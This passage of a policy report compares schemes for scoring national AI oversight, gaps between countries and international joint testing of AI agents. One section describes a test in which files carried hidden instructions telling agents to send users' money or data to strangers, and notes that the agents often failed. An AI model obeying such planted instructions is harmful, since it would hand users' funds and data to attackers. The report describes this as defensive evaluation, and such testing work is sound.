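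News coverage still has some advantages over official reporting. Journalists cover companies that never signed a code, harms below a legal threshold, and cases that a developer would prefer not to discuss. An authority could regularly compare the public databases with the confidential reports it receives. If a serious case appeared in the news but not in those reports, the authority would have good reason to send the developer a formal request for information.

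## How has countries' AI oversight been scored so far?

Researchers have scored whole countries on their AI oversight and designed a way to score national policies, but none of the main schemes grades an AI safety body as an organisation. The most detailed assessment of readiness for advanced AI, published in November 2026, covers 24 countries and finds that about a quarter have stable arrangements for reporting incidents. It also checks whether a government publishes a budget for AI governance, but not the budget's size or how many people it pays for.

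### The World Internet Conference's 24 countries

The assessment appears in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. Most of the writing group work at Chinese institutions, and China is one of the countries assessed. The researchers wanted to know how prepared each country is for the risks of the most capable AI, outside military uses. They chose countries at different stages of development that publish enough information to assess.

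| Income group | Countries |
|---|---|
| High (13) | Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Israel, Italy, Japan, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Korea, United Arab Emirates, United Kingdom, United States |
| Upper-middle (8) | Brazil, China, Indonesia, Mexico, South Africa, Thailand, Türkiye, Vietnam |
| Lower-middle and low (3) | Egypt, Ethiopia, India |

Like WHO's tool, the assessment has layers. Six dimensions contain 22 secondary indicators, which rest on 130 tertiary indicators.

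| Dimension | Secondary indicators | Tertiary indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions and organisation | 4 | 29 |
| Technical safety and evaluation | 4 | 22 |
| Verification and compliance | 3 | 18 |
| Risk monitoring, early warning and response | 3 | 18 |
| Accountability and ecosystem governance | 4 | 23 |
| Coordinated governance and capacity building | 4 | 20 |
| Total | 22 | 130 |

Each tertiary indicator is a yes-or-no question, such as whether the country has a national AI safety institute. The researchers used only public information, mainly laws, official announcements, membership lists and standards catalogues. They recorded laws and institutions as they stood on 31 August 2026. For actions such as enforcement or emergency exercises, they looked for records from 1 January 2024 onwards. They did not count a general data protection law as an AI rule, but they did count EU regulations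 for France, Germany and Italy.

The answers then determine a tier for each secondary indicator: S (the highest), A, B, C or D. Each tier has written conditions, and the researchers started at S and worked down until they reached a tier whose conditions the country met. They did not add up points or apply weights. They describe a country in tier S or A as having "relatively stable arrangements", although the conditions don't require an arrangement to have existed for any minimum time. WHO, by contrast, gives its top score only to requirements that an authority has met consistently over time.

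The researchers did not combine the tiers into a score for each dimension or country, and they warn readers not to treat the results as a ranking. Keeping the tiers separate avoids the main drawback of WHO's lowest-level rule, under which one weak function sets the whole grade. But a minister who wants to know whether the country's oversight is good enough gets 22 separate answers and no target to judge them against.

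A "no" means only that the researchers found no evidence in the sources they searched. A government that does something well but doesn't publish it therefore gets the same answer as one that does nothing.

### How a country earns a tier for its regulators

Indicator 1.2 covers coordination between agencies and "dedicated regulatory mechanisms". It rests on seven facts:

- 1.2.1: The country has a national body that coordinates AI governance, or a designated lead department.
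- 1.2.2: That body or department has documented responsibilities or procedures.
- 1.2.3: A law or formal regulation gives a specific authority power to regulate AI.
- 1.2.4: The country has an AI safety institute or an equivalent.
- 1.2.5: The coordinating body or lead department has published decisions, meeting records or other work since 2024.
- 1.2.6: The regulator has issued guidance, reports or enforcement decisions since 2024.
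- 1.2.7: Several departments have jointly issued AI rules, investigated or taken action.

| Tier | What the country needs |
|---|---|
| S | All seven |
| A | Both a coordinating body and a regulator, with published work from at least one; or either of them, with published work from the coordinating body and a joint action |
| B | A coordinating body or a regulator, and any one of the three records of activity |
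| C | A coordinating body, a regulator or an AI safety institute |
| D | None of these three |

A country could reach tier A by the second route with a lead department that publishes its decisions and has issued one set of AI rules jointly with another department, even if no regulator or other authority had legal power over AI companies.

A country needs an AI safety institute to reach tier S, the top of the scale, and having one is enough for tier C, near the bottom. An institute has no effect on whether a country gets A or B. A country with an institute as capable as Britain's but no lead department or regulator would be in tier C, below a country with an active committee but nobody who could test a model.

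The rules also treat very different activities as equivalent. A regulator satisfies 1.2.6 by either publishing a guidance note or fining a developer. WHO's assessors would ask for case files to see how the regulator had used its powers.

### How a country earns a tier for its resources

Indicator 1.3 covers organisation, "resource investment, willingness to govern, and implementation capacity". Much of it concerns how officials use AI in their own work, although its title is the closest match to WHO's requirements for money and staff. Its seven facts are a permanent body or dedicated post for AI governance, binding rules on the government's own use of AI, a published budget, a public register of government AI systems, AI training for civil servants, an audit report since 2024, and evidence that somebody acted on the audit.

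| Tier | What the country needs |
|---|---|
| S | A body or post, binding rules, a published budget, an audit report and action on its recommendations |
| A | A body or post, binding rules, and one of: a published budget, a register, training or an audit report |
| B | A body or post, and one of: binding rules, a published budget, a register or training |
| C | A body or post, binding rules or a register |
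| D | None of the three listed for tier C |

A country meets the budget condition if its dedicated money for AI governance is public. Funding earmarked for an AI safety institute qualifies, and even US$10,000 would be enough. The American testing centre's small budget therefore counts as much as the British institute's much larger one.

A country can also reach tier A without publishing a budget if it has one official in a dedicated AI post, a binding rule on how civil servants may use chatbots, and a training course. A country that published a large budget but met none of the other conditions would be in tier D.

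None of the 130 tertiary indicators counts staff. The closest are those for the dedicated post and the training for civil servants, but neither shows how many people can test a model. Britain's tier for resources would not change if the British institute lost half its technical staff. WHO's levels do not depend on headcount either, but its assessors check whether an authority has enough people for its workload.

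This indicator's best feature is that tier S requires somebody to have acted on an audit. This requirement resembles the continual improvement in WHO's level 4, and a government cannot meet it by passing a law. But the audit covers the government's own AI governance or use, so a country could meet the requirement by correcting a faulty welfare algorithm even if nobody supervised its AI developers.

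### What the 24 countries have in place

Countries did best on institutions and worst on technical safety, verification and accountability. The table gives the approximate share of countries in tier S or A for selected indicators, according to the World Internet Conference.

| Subject | Share in tier S or A |
|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | About two-thirds |
| Monitoring risks | About two-thirds |
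| Laws, policies and ethical rules | More than half |
| Coordination and regulators (1.2) | More than half |
| Safety research | Nearly half |
| Independent verification | More than 40% |
| Emergency response and review | About 40% |
| Adversarial testing and safety audits | Less than 40% |
| Permissions and responsibility for AI agents | About one-third |
| Sharing risk information across borders | Less than 30% |
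| Incident reporting | About one-quarter |
| Controls on deployment | About one-fifth |

These differences arise partly because tier A is harder to reach on some indicators than on others. For standards, a country needs a published national standard (a copy of an international one counts), membership of the relevant international committee, and one supporting arrangement, such as a work plan. For controls on deployment, it must have suspended, withdrawn or restricted an AI system since 2024, so a country with strong powers that had not needed to use them would get B at best. The low figure for deployment controls therefore shows that few governments have used such powers, though more may have them.

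The result for incident reporting should also be read with care. A quarter of the 24 countries is six. To reach tier A, a country needs an official reporting channel, a legal duty to report, and a published official record that an authority received or handled a specific incident. A country with a good confidential system would therefore be in tier B, which matters in Europe because the AI Office does not have to publish the reports it receives.

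A country can reach tier S on the indicator that covers "near-miss sharing" without any provision for near misses if an authority has responded to an incident listed in a public database.

Companies can also raise a country's tier. For adversarial testing, a country can reach tier A if domestic institutions have published tests of a specific model and of a complete system or agent. The sources include the safety documents that developers publish with their models, so the home country of a large developer could qualify even if its government had never tested anything. This is reasonable when assessing a country, but it would be a serious flaw when assessing an AI safety body.

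High-income countries were better prepared overall, with stronger rules, safety research, evaluation, specialised bodies and compliance arrangements. The other two income groups were well behind, at similar levels. Upper-middle-income countries had made progress on institutions and risk monitoring but were weaker on accountability and international cooperation. The lowest-income group had larger gaps in technical safety and accountability.

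The lowest-income group has only three members, so India accounts for a third of its results, and the group is too small to represent poorer countries in general. In the high-income group, the same EU law counts three times, for France, Germany and Italy. Rich governments may also publish more of what they do. If so, part of the gap between income groups reflects better record-keeping, as with COVID-19 death counts.

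### A framework for scoring policies

Prabhakar and colleagues' framework for national AI regulation, published in August 2026, assesses a policy portfolio instead of a country. The portfolio is the set of laws, regulations, strategies, official guidance, institutional mandates and budget commitments that a government had adopted by a fixed date. The researchers chose this unit because a country's best-known AI law may not represent its other AI policies. A statute may leave the details to later rules, and a voluntary guide may explain a practice more clearly than any law.

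The framework groups 25 criteria into five equally weighted categories: risk and safety, feasibility, scope, individual rights, and social and economic effects. Evaluators score each criterion's sub-criteria from 1 to 5. Each score has an anchor, a written description of what a portfolio must contain. In general, 1 means a provision is absent, 2 vague, 3 partial, 4 clear, and 5 fully specified. The evaluator picks the highest anchor that fits as a whole and cites the provision that supports it.

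The anchors are ordered, but the steps between them are not necessarily equal. A country might move from 1 to 2 by adding a sentence to a strategy, but need an act of parliament to move from 4 to 5.

Criterion 6, which covers institutional capacity and authority, comes closest to grading an AI safety body. The table paraphrases three of the five scoring anchors for each sub-criterion.

| Sub-criterion | Score of 1 | Score of 3 | Score of 5 |
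|---|---|---|---|
| 6.1 Oversight body | No body identified | A body with an unclear, limited or overlapping mandate | A dedicated body whose mandate covers all major policy areas |
| 6.2 Independence and authority | None specified | Some safeguards, but limited or unclear powers | Independence guaranteed, with powers to make rules, investigate and enforce |
| 6.3 Resources and expertise | Not mentioned | Some money, but not enough for the mandate | Substantial protected long-term funding, specified expertise, and plans to recruit, keep and train staff |
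| 6.4 Coordination between agencies | Not mentioned | Informal or occasional meetings | Permanent arrangements with leadership, resources and rules for sharing information |

These anchors improve on the yes-or-no facts for the 24 countries because an evaluator has to judge whether the money matches the mandate, so a token budget would not earn a 5. But the framework does not define "substantial", so two evaluators could disagree about whether the British institute's budget qualifies. The researchers recommend that at least two people score each portfolio separately and measure how far they agree before discussing any differences. They have not yet tested the framework this way.

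Resources have very little effect on the total. The overall score is an average of the five categories. Feasibility has six criteria, and criterion 6 has four sub-criteria, so the weight of sub-criterion 6.3 is:

1/5 × 1/6 × 1/4 = 1/120, or about 0.8%

Raising a government's score for resources from 1 to 5 would add only 0.03 points to its overall score. Prabhakar and colleagues tell readers to start with the separate results, partly because a strong innovation programme could otherwise conceal a weak regulator.

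The framework handles missing evidence more carefully than the 24-country assessment does. If the evaluator cannot establish from a search whether a provision exists, they mark the item "not scorable" and leave it out of the average. They give a score of 1 only after a search thorough enough to conclude that the provision is absent.

Leaving unscorable items out of the average is fairer to governments whose documents are hard to find or translate, but it could also reward secrecy. Suppose a government scored 5 on three parts of criterion 6 and 1 on resources, for an average of 4. If it withheld its funding documents and the evaluator marked resources as not scorable, its average would rise to 5. The framework partly guards against this by requiring evaluators to report the share of items they could score.

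### No full scores yet

Prabhakar and colleagues compare the policies of China, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. They chose the eight for their different legal systems and technical capacities, not as a representative sample. They describe each jurisdiction's policies but do not publish a full set of scores for any jurisdiction.

The only scores are illustrative ones for sub-criterion 8.4, which covers legal force. The EU's AI Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act would each get 5, and Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework, a detailed but voluntary guide, would get 2. These scores are not meant to measure the quality or practical influence of the three documents.

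An evaluator could defend a lower score for South Korea. The anchor for a 5 calls for "strong, clearly defined enforcement powers and penalties", and South Korea's fines are tiny compared with the EU's, though the power to order a company to stop may make up for that.

The framework's main limit is that it scores only what governments have written down. The staffing requirement in Article 70 of the AI Act would raise the EU's expertise score from the day it became law, before any authority had hired anyone. The British institute, which has no statutory powers, would probably score poorly on independence and authority however good its tests were. Prabhakar and colleagues acknowledge that a document review can overrate a carefully drafted law that nobody enforces and underrate an institution that works well without detailed published rules.

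### Readiness and responsible AI indices

Broader indices cover many more countries but have less to do with safety testing or supervision. The best known is the Government AI Readiness Index from Oxford Insights, a British consultancy, which ranks 195 governments in its 2025 edition. Credit Libanais describes the index as measuring how far a government can use AI to benefit the public. The index has 69 indicators in six groups: policy capacity, governance, infrastructure, public-sector adoption, development and diffusion, and resilience. A government can therefore raise its score by having computing power and using AI widely, whether or not anyone checks that the AI is safe.

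The Readiness Assessment Methodology of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, is closer to WHO's self-assessment. UNESCO says member states asked for it so that they could identify their position "along a continuum of dimensions". It covers a country's laws, social and economic conditions, education, science and technology, and is meant to help the country diagnose its own needs. UNESCO produced India's assessment, published in February 2026, with the country's technology ministry. The assessment drew on consultations with more than 600 people from government, universities, industry and other groups, according to Digital Watch's *AI Readiness Assessment Report highlights India’s progress and gaps in ethical AI*. Such consultations can uncover problems that official documents omit, but different people take part in each country, which makes the results hard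 to compare.

*Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) has the most evidence of any index on whether governments carry out their policies. Researchers in 135 countries and territories answered a survey of up to 382 questions about events between November 2023 and September 2025. The index scores each country from 0 to 100, and the average was about 35. Where a government had an active policy on a subject, the researchers found evidence of implementation in only 55% of cases overall and 45% in developing countries. According to a foreword to the report, 28 countries, about one in five, have independent oversight bodies.

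The index assesses AI from a human rights perspective, so safety and security is just one of its 17 policy indicators. Others include gender equality, labour protection and the environment. The index also covers the work of civil society groups and background conditions such as the rule of law and the share of low-carbon energy (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026, *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026*). A country loses points if there is credible evidence that its government uses AI in ways that seriously threaten human rights. The researchers found such evidence in 35 countries.

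Background conditions can outweigh AI policy in a country's overall score. Kosovo scored zero for AI policy but 18.6 overall, because it did well on background conditions. Somalia scored 9.6 for AI policy but 12.1 overall. The totals reasonably summarize how well people in each place are protected in general, but they are misleading as a comparison of the two governments' work on AI.

| Scheme | What it assesses | Coverage | Result |
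|---|---|---|---|
| World Internet Conference | A country | 24 countries | A tier for each of 22 indicators |
| Prabhakar and colleagues | A policy portfolio | Eight compared, none fully scored | Scores from 1 to 5 |
| Oxford Insights | A country's government | 195 governments | Score out of 100 and rank |
| UNESCO | A country | Countries assessed individually | A national diagnosis |
| Adams and colleagues | A country | 135 countries and territories | Score out of 100 and rank |

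Other researchers reuse these results, including their weaknesses. Schwab and colleagues, for example, include the Oxford ranking in their scoring of twenty jurisdictions. They give a founding AI safety institute full marks for institutional status, regardless of what it can do.

### Where the same country comes out differently

Several Asian countries rank much higher for AI readiness than for responsible AI. The Oxford readiness ranks come from Cruz (2025), *Philippines improves seven spots in Government AI Readiness Index*, except India's, which comes from The Astana Times' *South and Central Asia Steps Up AI Readiness*.

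| Country | Oxford Insights 2025, out of 195 | Global Index on Responsible AI 2026, out of 135 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 6th | 42nd |
| India | 27th | 46th |
| Thailand | 32nd | 60th |
| Malaysia | 37th | 54th |
| Indonesia | 42nd | 53rd |
| Philippines | 49th | 68th |

China is in the top 4% of one ranking and only just in the top third of the other. Both results can be true because a government can be very well equipped to use AI and still give citizens little say in how it does so. In the responsible AI index, China scored 33 out of 100 for civil society engagement and 31 for AI in public services, which covers, among other things, whether the government discloses its own algorithms.

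Yet China scored 64 for trust and safety, slightly above the European average of 63. Of the index's five dimensions, this is the most relevant to an AI safety body, although it also includes consumer protection and how peaceful a country is. Someone who judged China's safety rules by its overall rank would underestimate them.

India's results depend partly on how a scheme scores plans. The Astana Times reports that the Oxford index gave India credit for new AI governance guidelines, a planned national AI Governance Group, and nearly US$1.3 billion for AI infrastructure over five years. Under Prabhakar and colleagues' anchors, the planned group could earn a 3, the middling score for a proposed oversight body with an unclear mandate. It could earn nothing in the 24-country assessment, where a country scores "no" until a coordinating body exists or the government designates a lead department.

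The United States' results would depend on whether state law counts. Prabhakar and colleagues exclude state law, including California's law on advanced models, unless an evaluator declares otherwise. The World Internet Conference counts state law, so California's law can help the country reach tier A for its laws, even though Congress has passed no comprehensive AI statute.

The cut-off dates also exclude some relevant events. The responsible AI index stops at September 2025, before South Korea's AI law took effect and almost a year before the EU could enforce its rules on general-purpose models. The 24-country assessment stops on 31 August 2026, shortly before the British institute temporarily lost access to new American models. A later cut-off might not have changed Britain's result, because the relevant indicator measures only whether arrangements for testing before release exist, not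 whether a foreign government can interrupt them.

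## How wide are the gaps between countries, and could one body rely on another?

Many countries that import AI models have no binding rules aimed at those models, and the public bodies that can test a model usually cannot make its developer change it. An importing country could rely on a better-equipped body abroad for some testing, but it would still have to detect harm at home. Institutes and offices from nine countries and the European Union have run joint tests since 2024. The tests exposed problems with translation and scoring that the participants would have to solve before one government could safely base a decision on another's results.

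### Twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer

In August 2026, Schwab and colleagues mapped the rules on general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions where no company trains frontier models. They set the frontier threshold at 10²⁶ calculations used in training. Five of the jurisdictions are European (the EU, France, Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom), five are Asian (India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan), three are African (Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa) and three are Latin American (Brazil, Chile and Peru). The other four are Australia, Canada, Israel and the United Arab Emirates. Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada are well-known developers, but the estimated computing power used to train their models is below the threshold.

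Five researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and the websites of ministries and regulators in June and July 2026. They split each relevant document into provisions, usually one per section, and kept those on four subjects: assessing large-scale risks, testing models or checking claims about them, banning uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. An AI model helped extract about 80% of the records, and a researcher checked each one against the original text.

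The team recorded a "confirmed absence" only after it had finished searching a jurisdiction, found nothing on the subject, and shown its report to an outside expert. If it could not finish the search, it marked the subject as uncertain. A "no" recorded this way has a stronger basis than one in the World Internet Conference's assessment, but it could still be wrong, because nobody on the team read Arabic, German, Hebrew or Korean well enough to search without translation software. The team also excluded laws with no specific link to general-purpose AI, so a country with a confirmed absence may have general laws that apply.

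The mapping contains 382 provisions and 205 confirmed absences. Only 85 of the provisions, or 22%, are binding law in force. The EU has 26 of these and Brazil 18, while ten jurisdictions have none. Many binding provisions also impose no duties on the companies that build models, including all twelve British ones, which are in laws on online safety and crime. The paper's summary says that no jurisdiction outside the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models, but its detailed findings list an article of South Korea's AI Basic Act as such a requirement.

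The 22% figure is based on the legal form of the rules, which can differ from their practical force. Japan has no binding provisions in the mapping, but a Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey".

### Bodies that can test but not enforce

Schwab and colleagues found 144 public bodies with a role in governing AI. Governments created only 31 of them for that purpose. The rest are mostly ministries, financial supervisors, data protection authorities and other organisations that took on AI later.

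The paper classes nine of the 144 bodies as dedicated AI regulators, but this overstates the number because five of them are safety institutes with no enforcement powers: the British AI Security Institute and its counterparts in Australia, Canada, Germany and India. Of the 31 bodies created for AI, four have enforcement powers on paper. These are the EU AI Office, two bodies in the United Arab Emirates, and a Kenyan commissioner's office that exists only in a bill.

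Eleven jurisdictions have a body that evaluates models. The paper is inconsistent about whether any of these bodies can act on the results. It says in several places that the EU AI Office can, but in another that no safety or evaluation institute has enforcement powers. Both statements are true if "institute" means only the ten national bodies. The Office's powers under the AI Act support this reading.

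The paper also says that no provision names any of the eleven, including the Office, as the monitor of an AI ban. This finding is about the wording of the bans, though, and the Office does supervise some of the products they cover under powers it gained in July 2026.

### Four kinds of gap

A country can lack any of four things, and having one does not supply the others.

| Gap | What is missing | Could another country's body fill it? |
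|---|---|---|
| Authority | Power to demand information or order changes | Partly |
| Technical staff and computing | People and machines to test models | Mostly |
| Access to models | Permission to test before release, or with safeguards off | Mostly |
| Detection of local harm | Reports from the people and organisations affected | No |

The mapping is most informative about authority and detection. These are its findings for nine jurisdictions in Africa, Latin America and Asia:

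| Jurisdiction | Binding rules on general-purpose AI | Evaluation body | Duty to report serious incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | None; a bill is pending | None named | Planned channel only |
| Nigeria | None; a bill is pending | None named | None |
| South Africa | None | None named | None |
| Brazil | For courts, elections and crime | None named | Binding within the courts |
| Chile | None; a bill is pending | None named | None |
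| Peru | Criminal law | None named | None |
| India | For online intermediaries | Safety institute | Through existing channels, such as cyber-incident reporting |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act | Safety institute | Voluntary, for financial companies |
| Taiwan | Two laws for particular sectors | None named | None |

Some of the countries with empty cells have proposed ambitious laws. If the bills in Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria passed, they would impose duties on developers that are among the most demanding outside the EU. But Brazil's general AI bill has been before its legislature for more than three years, and two Chilean experts expected their country's bill to go no further in its present form. South Africa withdrew its draft AI policy in April 2026.

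Schwab and colleagues scored countries out of 10 for national resources and computing, giving Peru 0.17, Kenya 0.56 and Japan 6.48. This is their closest measure of testing capacity, since they did not count evaluators, budgets or the computers available to evaluators. The score also includes minerals and chip factories, so it is weak evidence of who could test a model. The 24-country assessment also found larger gaps in technical safety in its poorest group.

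Early access to models depends mainly on developers in the United States and China. Even a body with skilled staff can lose it, as the British institute did for 17 days in 2026. Without an agreement, evaluators can still test a model after its release, but they cannot warn anyone beforehand.

Detection is weak even in some rich countries. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no rule of their own that requires reporting of serious AI incidents, although EU law requires it in France and Germany. Of the 27 reporting provisions in the sample, only three set both a deadline and a consequence for missing it. Two are in EU law, and the third requires Brazilian courts to report harmful events involving generative AI within 72 hours.

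Several countries route AI reports through older systems, which saves money but limits what officials learn. A financial supervisor learns of an AI failure if it leads to a suspicious transaction. A failure that causes no fraud, data leak or service outage may not trigger any report, however serious. No jurisdiction in the sample has a body responsible for combining reports across developers and products, so if several chatbots gave the same dangerous medical advice, each case might look like an isolated fault.

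### What a country that only imports models needs

The most urgent gap for an importing country is in detecting harm, because nobody abroad can do that for it. A laboratory in London can test whether a model helps people make weapons, but its staff will not hear that fraudsters are using the model to imitate a Kenyan bank. Similarly, a medicines regulator that relies on a foreign assessment still has to watch for harm among its own country's patients.

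An importing country would struggle to enforce an order against a developer with no local office, but it can regulate the local banks, hospitals and ministries that use the model. Some financial supervisors already oversee how banks use AI. The United Arab Emirates' central bank, for example, has only issued guidance on AI, but a bank that ignored it would risk its licence.

Governments can also set conditions as buyers. Japan's 2026 procurement guideline uses check sheets to impose tests on AI suppliers, with checks before release and after major updates. A small country buying alone has less bargaining power, but several could ask suppliers for the same evidence.

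Computing power and early access matter less to an importer, because repeating every test of a model's dangerous abilities would mostly duplicate work done elsewhere. It still needs a few people who can read a foreign test report, notice what it leaves out and run extra tests in local languages. Free software makes this easier. France's evaluation institute advises bodies with few resources to start with lightweight tests and go deeper only if these reveal a problem, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

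An importing country may also be able to rely on some of another regulator's authority. Schwab and colleagues describe how a country could keep its own database of serious incidents, using the EU's categories of harm, and share it with the AI Office, which could then demand answers from the developer. They warn that the better-resourced side tends to set the agenda and methods in such partnerships.

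Importers could also benefit from EU rules without any formal arrangement if the rules led a developer to change the model it sells everywhere. But a developer can often comply by giving European customers more documents while selling the same model, and then people elsewhere would gain little.

### The international network and its joint tests

The main forum for cooperation on testing is the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which first met in November 2024. Its *Mission statement* (2024) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The membership was the same in July 2026. Kenya is the only African member, and no member is from Latin America.

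In December 2025 the members renamed their network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made Britain its coordinator. The British government said in its press release, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, that the change reflects long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Hersey and Yoo (2025) noted in *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name* that it followed similar changes elsewhere.

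The network has run three joint tests. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first, a pilot that used a single model as a proof of concept (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second in February 2025 to examine how results change with the language used (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025). The third, whose results the network first published in July 2025, tested AI agents. Britain led the part on cybersecurity, and the EU AI Office was one of three members that ran those tests (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network*, 2025).

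Singapore led the other part, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, *International Joint Testing Exercise*, 2026). Two models acted as agents on 156 tasks in each of nine languages, using simulated tools such as email or banking. Some tasks were harmful requests, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless requests, but a file contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money or data to a stranger. In a third group, the agent had to detect a risk itself, such as a password in a text it was about to publish.

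Native speakers judged whether the agent had behaved safely, and two other AI models judged the same records. The table gives the range across languages. The four models are all different.

| | Larger model, closed weights | Smaller model, open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Agent: share of tasks passed | 33–57% | 14–35% |
| AI judge: share of verdicts that differed from the human one | 15–36% | 23–41% |

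The disagreements matter for whether one institute can rely on another's results, because AI judges make large-scale testing affordable. If one institute used the better AI judge and another used people, their verdicts on the same records could differ in more than a third of cases in some languages. Disagreement was highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, which suggests that automated scoring may work least well in some of the countries that most need cheap tests. The AI judges were usually too lenient. In one case, they classed a request to move money out of stolen accounts as innocent.

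The pass rates are also hard to interpret. On some tasks an agent failed if it could not use its tools properly, so a low score could mean it was incompetent rather than dangerous. Translation could also break a tool if a translator changed a name in the task but not in the code. Each result came from a single run. The overall pass rate was slightly higher in English, but only one of the two agents did better in English, and the researchers found no consistent pattern across languages.

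This part of the exercise is weak evidence of whether different laboratories would get the same result. Singapore ran the main tests, and the other members judged the records in their own languages. France tried a different model and different instructions for the judge. South Korea varied the setting that controls how random a model's answers are and found no significant effect. These variations help evaluators decide which settings to control, but neither country independently repeated the whole test.

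Seah and colleagues say they aimed to improve methods rather than grade models, and the exercise was useful for that purpose. It also showed that a member without a large laboratory can contribute, since Kenya wrote ten of the fraud tasks, including phishing and impersonation, and the tools for them.

### What reliance would require

Before a government could rely on another body's tests, the two would need shared methods. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first common guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Under this guidance, evaluators should always use the same scoring criteria and graders when they compare models, and check a sample of automated scores against human judgements. They may adapt the prompts to each model if the aim is to find the most it can do.

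That flexibility is sensible, but two careful laboratories could still reach different results because one found better prompts. Under the guidance, evaluators should record every change, which would help a reader understand the difference. The guidance does not cover agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, or how to interpret results. These are among the subjects where an importing country would most want help. The network plans to work on agents next. The AI Security Institute reported in February 2026 that members had not settled how to test complete AI systems as opposed to models.

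The relying government would also need the full report. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), recommends that a report include the test's purpose, methods, settings, limits, margin of error, and any conflict of interest. If a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, its true accuracy is likely between 74% and 89%, so another model that scores 87 may be no better.

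But ISED advises evaluators to leave some details, such as methods for getting past safeguards, out of public reports and to share them only with trusted bodies, for example the network's members. A country outside the network might receive only the public version, from which it could learn that a weakness exists but not how to check whether a local product has it. WHO's procedure for medicines avoids this problem by giving the national authority the confidential reports as well.

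As with medicines, both governments must also be assessing the same product. The relying government would have to check that its version of the model, hidden instructions, safeguards and available tools match those that were tested. A report on the bare model would be a poor guide to a hospital chatbot built on it, and a major update could make the report obsolete within weeks.

One body may sometimes have no report from another to rely on, because countries' rules cover different models. The EU presumes that a model poses large-scale risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. South Korea's threshold is ten times higher, and a model must also meet two further conditions. The developer of a model between the two thresholds would have duties in the EU, but the model would fall outside South Korea's strictest category.

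Governments may find it harder to trust each other than to agree on common methods. NIST (2026), the parent agency of the American testing centre, said in February that the centre would "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network as well as for rigorous measurement. Other members presumably defend their own interests too, but most of the leading developers are American. The White House reportedly asked those developers to withhold models from Britain. Any country relying on British tests would then have lost its early warning too, despite having no part in the dispute.

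For now, a government could use a foreign report as a reason to question a supplier or a guide to what it should test itself. That requires less agreement than accepting the report's result, and a mistake in the report would do less damage.

### Training and other help

UNESCO's readiness assessment helps a government identify its needs, but someone still has to train the staff and pay for the equipment.

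China is offering an alternative to the institutes' network. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Its headquarters are in Shanghai, and its stated aim is to make AI beneficial, safe and fair, according to *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and said that every nation needed "a seat at the table". The founders include ten African and twelve Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026), so WAICO includes many governments outside the institutes' network.

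At the same event, President Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 training places on AI over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). The pledge is China's own, not a WAICO programme. It averages 1,000 places a year, about twice the 488 medicines regulators that WHO trained in 2025 to help countries carry out their development plans. But WHO's training addressed gaps found by an assessment. China's places are described only as "AI-focused", so they could go to programmers or business managers as easily as to people who test models or investigate incidents.

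Brazil, Ethiopia and Indonesia are founding members of WAICO but do not belong to the institutes' network. They could learn testing methods from China and still want to use British or Singaporean test results. This would be much easier if both groups described their tests the same way.

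## What would a maturity framework for AI safety bodies contain?

A maturity framework for AI safety bodies could borrow WHO's requirements for inspection and vigilance with moderate changes. The requirements for authorisation, licensing and lot release would transfer badly, mainly because most developers need no permission to release a model. A body's grade would depend heavily on which functions the assessors counted. Under WHO's rules, a skilled institute without legal powers would be at level 1 if the assessors counted inspection, but could reach level 3 if they left it out.

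### Which medicines functions have an AI counterpart?

| Medicines function | Nearest AI counterpart | Fit | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Checking a developer's security, test records and control of AI agents | Good | Both examine how an organisation works |
| Vigilance | Collecting and analysing reports of AI incidents | Good | Both look for harm after release, though AI has fewer people who must report it |
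| Laboratory testing | Testing models | Partial | Testers have no agreed limits to test against |
| Clinical trials oversight | Overseeing risky tests and the use of unreleased models | Partial | The people at risk may not be taking part |
| Market surveillance | Checking products already on sale | Partial | An altered model is not necessarily a fake one |
| Marketing authorisation | Approval before release | Poor | Few countries require it |
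| Licensing of establishments | A licence to develop advanced models | Poor | Developers rarely need one |
| Lot release | Checking each new version | Poor | Copies of a model are identical |

Clinical trials oversight, which protects people who have agreed to take part in a trial of a medicine, is also relevant to AI. An AI agent being tested can harm people who don't know about the test, as the British institute's agents could have done in July 2026. An AI version of this oversight would therefore have to consider the danger to outsiders, and cover both tests on the open internet and developers' own use of unreleased models.

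Medicines regulators carry out market surveillance by buying products from shops and testing them. An AI tester could similarly open an ordinary customer account and check whether the product has the safeguards its developer described. Reddy lists a WHO requirement for procedures that let the public report suspected fake medicines, which would be easy to apply to AI. The closest equivalent of a falsified medicine is an altered copy of an open-weight model, which anyone can download, although the person who altered it was often entitled to do so.

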